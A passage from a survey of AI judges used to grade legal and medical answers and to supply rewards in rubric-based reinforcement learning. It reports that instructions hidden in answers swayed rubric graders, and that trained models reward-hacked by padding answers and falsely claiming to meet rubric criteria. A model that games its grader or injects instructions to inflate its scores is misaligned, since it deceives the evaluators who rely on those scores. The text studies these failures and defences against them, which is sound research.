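| Examiner C | 8 | Good, with an acceptable omission |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |

All three judges named the missing section in their explanations, and none of the graders overlooked it. The graders agreed that the conclusions were right and differed only over how much to deduct for the omission, which one more sentence in the grading regulation would have settled.

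Both readings of the regulation are defensible, but an evaluator who chose the judge that agreed best with the three examiners on average would always get the majority's reading. Without the three answers that omitted the section, the examiners were nearly as consistent as the judges, with an alpha of 0.73 compared with 0.79.

The study also has some evidence on whether a judge that has the model answer still benefits from knowing the law. Eight of the judges were also tested on the same exam. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam result doesn't predict how it judges, but they mainly measured which side a judge took in the dispute. Their figures for overall agreement suggest otherwise. The three models with the best exam results had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.68 with the examiners' marks, and the other five had 0.27 to 0.55. With only eight models and 15 answers,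 this is weak evidence at most.

### Wrong answers that passed

Agreement figures combine false passes and false fails, which can have quite different causes. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately for questions about fire-safety law that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered the questions and judged its own answers against the agency's official ones. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts.

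| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge passed about 3% of the incorrect answers and failed 15% of the correct ones. The incorrect answers it passed were typically generic. One left out the required mention of the Ministry of National Defense, but the judge accepted it because it was right in general terms. A self-contained criterion naming the ministry would probably have caught this. The correct answers it failed often included accurate details that were missing from a short official answer.

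The two human checkers weren't legal experts, but they had the official answer and the relevant laws, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). This supports the idea that an official answer can replace expertise. But without legal experts, nobody in the study could have noticed a mistake in that answer.

Nagl describes a much more serious case of false passes, from a Polish study. Models wrote three judgments for the exam for joining Poland's public procurement appeals board. The AI judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The AI judge evidently awarded points for everything the judgments contained and didn't treat any single error as fatal. Nagl recommends that examiners define fatal errors in advance, although no one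 has tested whether that would have changed these three results.

Other mistakes involve no specialist knowledge. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote sensible legal analyses of the 15 answers but gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in its explanations that the candidates' reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but still gave them high marks because their conclusions were right. Similarly, the judges of hospital agents in Ghafouri's tests noticed that two numbers differed but still passed the run.

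Supplying missing facts or records won't prevent mistakes like these. If the judge identifies an error but has no guidance on how many points to deduct, the rubric needs a rule. If the judge fails to apply a rule it was given, only a better judge or a check on its output will help. Evaluators can't tell which remedy to try from an overall agreement figure, so someone has to read the verdicts where the judge and the experts disagree.

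### Safeguards for legal grading

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a judge that grades law exams:

- **A rubric for the specific task.** It gives credit for arguments and not only for conclusions, and it covers other defensible solutions. The examiner writes or approves it before grading starts.
- **Evidence that a program can check.** The judge quotes a passage for each criterion, and a program confirms that the passage is in the answer.
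- **Probes.** The evaluators test the judge with answers designed to fool it. In one study of rubric-based graders, instructions hidden in an answer changed the grade as intended in 56.9% of attacks.
- **Repeated runs.** These reveal verdicts that change from one run to the next.
- **Calibration.** The evaluators compare the judge with human grades that people gave without seeing the judge's.
- **Logging.** A record of the grading lets others review it later.
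- **A human examiner.** The examiner reads every answer and makes the final decision.

The second safeguard catches invented evidence but not wrong verdicts because, as Nagl acknowledges, a quotation can show only that a passage exists, even if the passage doesn't meet the criterion. Repeated runs don't make up for missing knowledge either, since a judge that doesn't know a rule will probably get it wrong every time. The safeguards that bring in legal knowledge are the rubric, the calibration and the examiner.

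They also take a lot of experts' time. In one Chinese legal test, experts spent about three hours writing each question and its rubric. An examiner who reads every answer saves little time, although German law requires an examiner to do so for professional exams anyway. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using such a judge to give students feedback, score legal tests of AI models, and assist an examiner, but not to replace one. No one has yet tested all the safeguards together.

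Nagl also found no study that checked how a judge treats a defensible solution the rubric's author hadn't foreseen, or whether it penalizes a student twice for one early mistake that affects later steps. These are the hardest cases, and both require the judge to understand the law beyond what the rubric contains.

### Adding more judges

A majority vote among several cheap judges can replace an expensive expert if the judges' mistakes are independent. If each judge independently misses 30% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 22%, and a majority vote of 25 misses about 2%.

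But judges may all lack the same fact. Suppose every judge misses the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each judge still misses 30% overall, so testing one judge at a time would show no difference.

| Number of judges | Errors missed, independent mistakes | Errors missed, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% |
| 25 | 2% | 20% |

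Three judges do about equally well in both cases. After that, more judges hardly help if they have a blind spot in common.

The Thai study shows how alike AI judges can be. Its 26 models came from many companies and ranged from small open models to the most expensive ones available, yet most of them agreed with the majority of the examiners on the disputed answers. Neither side was clearly wrong, so this agreement isn't a shared error. But a vote among those judges would have hidden the disagreement between qualified examiners, and if the majority reading had been a mistake, the vote would have confirmed it.

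Judges can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text, so agreement within a panel is a poor substitute for expert labels. Choosing models from different companies might reduce this problem. Without the model answer, the three main judges in the Thai study still had an alpha of 0.47, which was higher than the examiners' alpha with it, but this doesn't show that the judges had worked out the law correctly.

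### How many expert labels a judge can save

A more careful approach is to let the judge grade everything, have experts grade a sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. Agnoli and colleagues did this when they measured how often the pages that Google's summaries cited supported the statements in them. A small model called HallOumi checked 12,175 statements and found 47.1% supported. Two people then checked 100 statements. HallOumi had accepted 76.1% of the statements that they considered supported, and rejected 90.9% of the others. The corrected figure is

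(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

or 56.7%. The correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on the 100 human labels. The 95% confidence interval was 46.1% to 48.2% before the correction and 45.3% to 68.6% after it. Thousands of automatic verdicts couldn't make up for the small number of human ones.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This is true even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

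The judge's verdicts reduce the number of expert labels needed only to the extent that they vary with the true verdicts. If the correlation between the two is r, the best correction of this type needs 1 − r² times as many expert labels for the same precision. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right 90% of the time, the reduction depends on which mistakes the judge makes.

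| Judge's mistakes per 100 answers | Expert labels needed to match 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Fails 10 right answers, passes no wrong ones | 556 |
| Fails 5 right answers, passes 5 wrong ones | 802 |
| Fails no right answers, passes all 10 wrong ones | 1,000 |

The judge in the last row passes everything, so although 90% of its verdicts are right, they contain no information and save no labels. The number of labels falls toward 500 as both accuracies approach 100%, but never goes below 500.

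The limit matters most when a new model is better than any available judge, which is also when experts are hardest to find. It doesn't apply if the judge grades more accurately than the model answers, which a good answer key can make possible. In the Korean study, 72% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, but 88% of its verdicts were right because it had the official answers, which someone at the fire agency still had to write. The correlation between its verdicts and the human ones was 0.76, so about 430 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be as informative as 1,000 human labels alone.

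## Systems trained or revised on a judge's verdicts

A judging error makes a rubric score less accurate, and if developers train a model on that score, the error also changes the model.

Most of the training experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, where

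advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Leniency that raises every score equally doesn't change which answers training favors. But if the judge gives the same score to an answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose, training doesn't favor the right one. Ties of this kind were the most common result when Farrow and colleagues planted clinical errors in answers.

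A judge that lacks a fact can also reward guessing. Suppose a rubric awards 8 points for "Gives the correct dose" of an unfamiliar drug, and the judge passes right doses 95% of the time and wrong ones 80%. An answer with no dose gets nothing, since any judge can see the omission. A wrong guess gets 6.4 points on average, and the right dose gets 7.6. Training on these scores rewards the model much more for stating any dose than for getting it right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score should measure.

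### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, using a reference answer for each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the team turned its verdicts into a reward in two ways. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program took a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Compared with training on a single rating and no rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. (These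 are relative gains, not percentage points.)

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from the model learning to produce answers that judge scores highly, whether or not they are better. GPQA Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is more convincing.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, which allowed a comparison of different rewards.

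| Reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric from the question and reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer did, so part of the benefit probably comes from telling the judge what to look for. Letting the rubric's writer see the reference added another 3.9 percentage points, although the judge still saw only the rubric, as one would expect if the writer was passing on facts and priorities it couldn't supply itself. Without references, using GPT-4o instead of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the rubrics made less difference, raising the score from 31.9% to 34.2%.

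The team also varied the judge that supplied the training reward.

| Training judge | Score with rubric | Score with overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained most from the rubric, which suggests that criteria can make up for some of the knowledge a small judge lacks. But the 7B judge did better than the 14B one, so differences of a point or two may be noise. In a separate test, judges of several sizes compared clinician-approved answers with versions that o3 had made worse. Rubrics helped every judge, especially the small ones. However, some of the worsened answers were merely vague or curt, so the test doesn't isolate medical knowledge.

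### Regrading with stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on one judge's verdicts, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers with the same rubrics. They counted the criteria that the training judge had begun to pass since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, but that all three stronger judges rejected.

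| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The starting levels are high partly because a verdict that has just changed from "not met" to "met" is more likely than most to be a mistake, so the increase is better evidence of reward hacking than the levels themselves. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, are also consistent with reward hacking. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277 with the weaker training judge, but reached 0.316 and held steady with the stronger one.

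The two training judges performed fairly similarly when compared with experts on answers from older models. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80 in both. But in training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. Training reinforces answers that exploit a judge's errors, so accuracy on ordinary answers can understate how often the judge will be wrong in training.

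*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, regraded answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points, which a constant difference in strictness can't explain. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell more than 21 points from its peak.

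*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a judge from the training judge's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, on about a quarter of HealthBench's shared criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

### Are factual criteria worse?

None of these comparisons gives the gap between the two judges separately for factual criteria, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

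Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These errors look more like careless reading than missing knowledge, but the model that described them was told to leave out all subject matter, so it couldn't have reported that a judge didn't know two drugs were different. Accepting a related concept as equivalent could easily come from that kind of missing knowledge.

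*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an even simpler exploit, in which the models' answers increasingly included claims to have satisfied the rubric but lacked the derivation or explanation that the question required. The judge often gave these answers high scores, which fell when the answers were regraded with an instruction not to reward such claims. A judge needs little expertise to notice that a derivation is missing.

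The *Rubric Dropout* results suggest that substantive criteria do suffer more. The method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so the model can't rely on one easy criterion. Leaving out about half raised Sonnet's pass rate on criteria about the patient's context from 31.3% to 44.0%, but the rate on communication criteria rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. These are the stronger judge's pass rates, though, not the gap between the judges.

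### Errors outside the rubric

A better judge can't penalize an error that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model they had trained using the stronger judge to the untrained one. The three regrading judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated completeness 1.07 points higher after training and factual correctness 0.85 points lower.

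About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria for including something, and only 3.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify correctness independently. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given question, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to make more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The correctness scale counted errors (five or more false claims got the lowest rating), so a longer answer could score lower even if each claim was as reliable as before, though a patient would still have more false claims to read.

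*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, shows that a rubric score may reflect little of a model's factual accuracy. Training with a reward for factual accuracy roughly halved the rates of refuted and uncertain claims, but the model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a variant without that training.

The way a rubric adds up points can also cause harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so a difference between judges can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. The answers became four times as long, and one didn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

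This was predictable from the rewards before any training. Deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered its reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A judge that noticed the missing recommendation could only withhold the few points assigned to it. Naming an extra item without analyzing it added 7.3 points.

### Can better judges or rubrics close the gap?

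Stronger judges clearly help, but a judge's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it works for training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model separately with each of five judges, using the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, produced a model that exceeded a 4,000-character limit in 97% of its answers. In a test that cut answers off at about that length, the model scored lower than before training.

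Some small judges do as well as larger ones, or better. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a 32-billion-parameter judge competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one and a leading commercial model when all used the same rubrics. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised a science score from 0.232 to 0.643, a bigger gain than with a larger judge. GPT-4o graded the results, and human reviewers agreed with its preferences in 69 of 72 cases, excluding ties. Such small judges may suffice because the rubrics state the facts, but neither comparison tests that directly.

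Liu and colleagues got their best results from two judges. Averaging Gemini and DeepSeek scores gave 0.307, and ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised this to 0.347. A different pair, also weighted by each judge's confidence, reached 0.364. Like any panel, a pair of judges can't catch an error that both miss.

In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that earn full marks, and the rubric is then revised until those answers lose points. For example, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the revised one also checks the continent. Models trained with the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 settings. But a model has to recognize the error first, as with *Rubricon*'s negative probing. Model-written penalties have also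 done little in training so far. Removing them all left Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench score at 37.2%.

Shen and colleagues report that their method of splitting and filtering criteria raised the training reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Because training optimizes this reward, it can rise without the answers improving. The method's gains on HealthBench's hardest questions are better evidence of improvement. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) regrades answers with two judges that see a correct answer but not the rubric, to check whether the answers improved. The gains held up but were small, about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale with one of the judges.

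*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes awarding points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a specified serious failure. This change raised the score on the shared criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

None of these studies had doctors or scientists regrade the trained models' answers in full. The "stronger" grade nearly always comes from another model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the judge used in training.

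### Revising answers on a judge's report

A judge can also steer a system without training it, by listing defects for the system to fix. False fails then matter more than in training, because the system may change something that was right.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 constraints, such as limits on length or required keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported defects, the model that had written each response revised it once, and a program checked the result. They ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems.

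| | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, the uninformed judge saw only the response, not the instructions. Given its reports, the model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when it had no report. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the rest were side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

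This judge lacked information about the task rather than medical or technical knowledge. It could not have used expertise to work out that the user wanted fewer than 100 words, and it needed none to count the words once it had the instructions. A medical judge usually has the question but may not know the right dose. In both cases, the judge has to guess because it lacks a fact it needs, and the system then acts on that guess.

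The factual questions come closer to testing the effect of missing knowledge, because the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source passage. Revision using its reports lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, while revision with no report lowered it to 74%, so bad reports did little harm beyond that of revising at all. When Gemini was given the passage, accuracy rose only about 1 point above the starting level, compared with almost 16 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the same passage.
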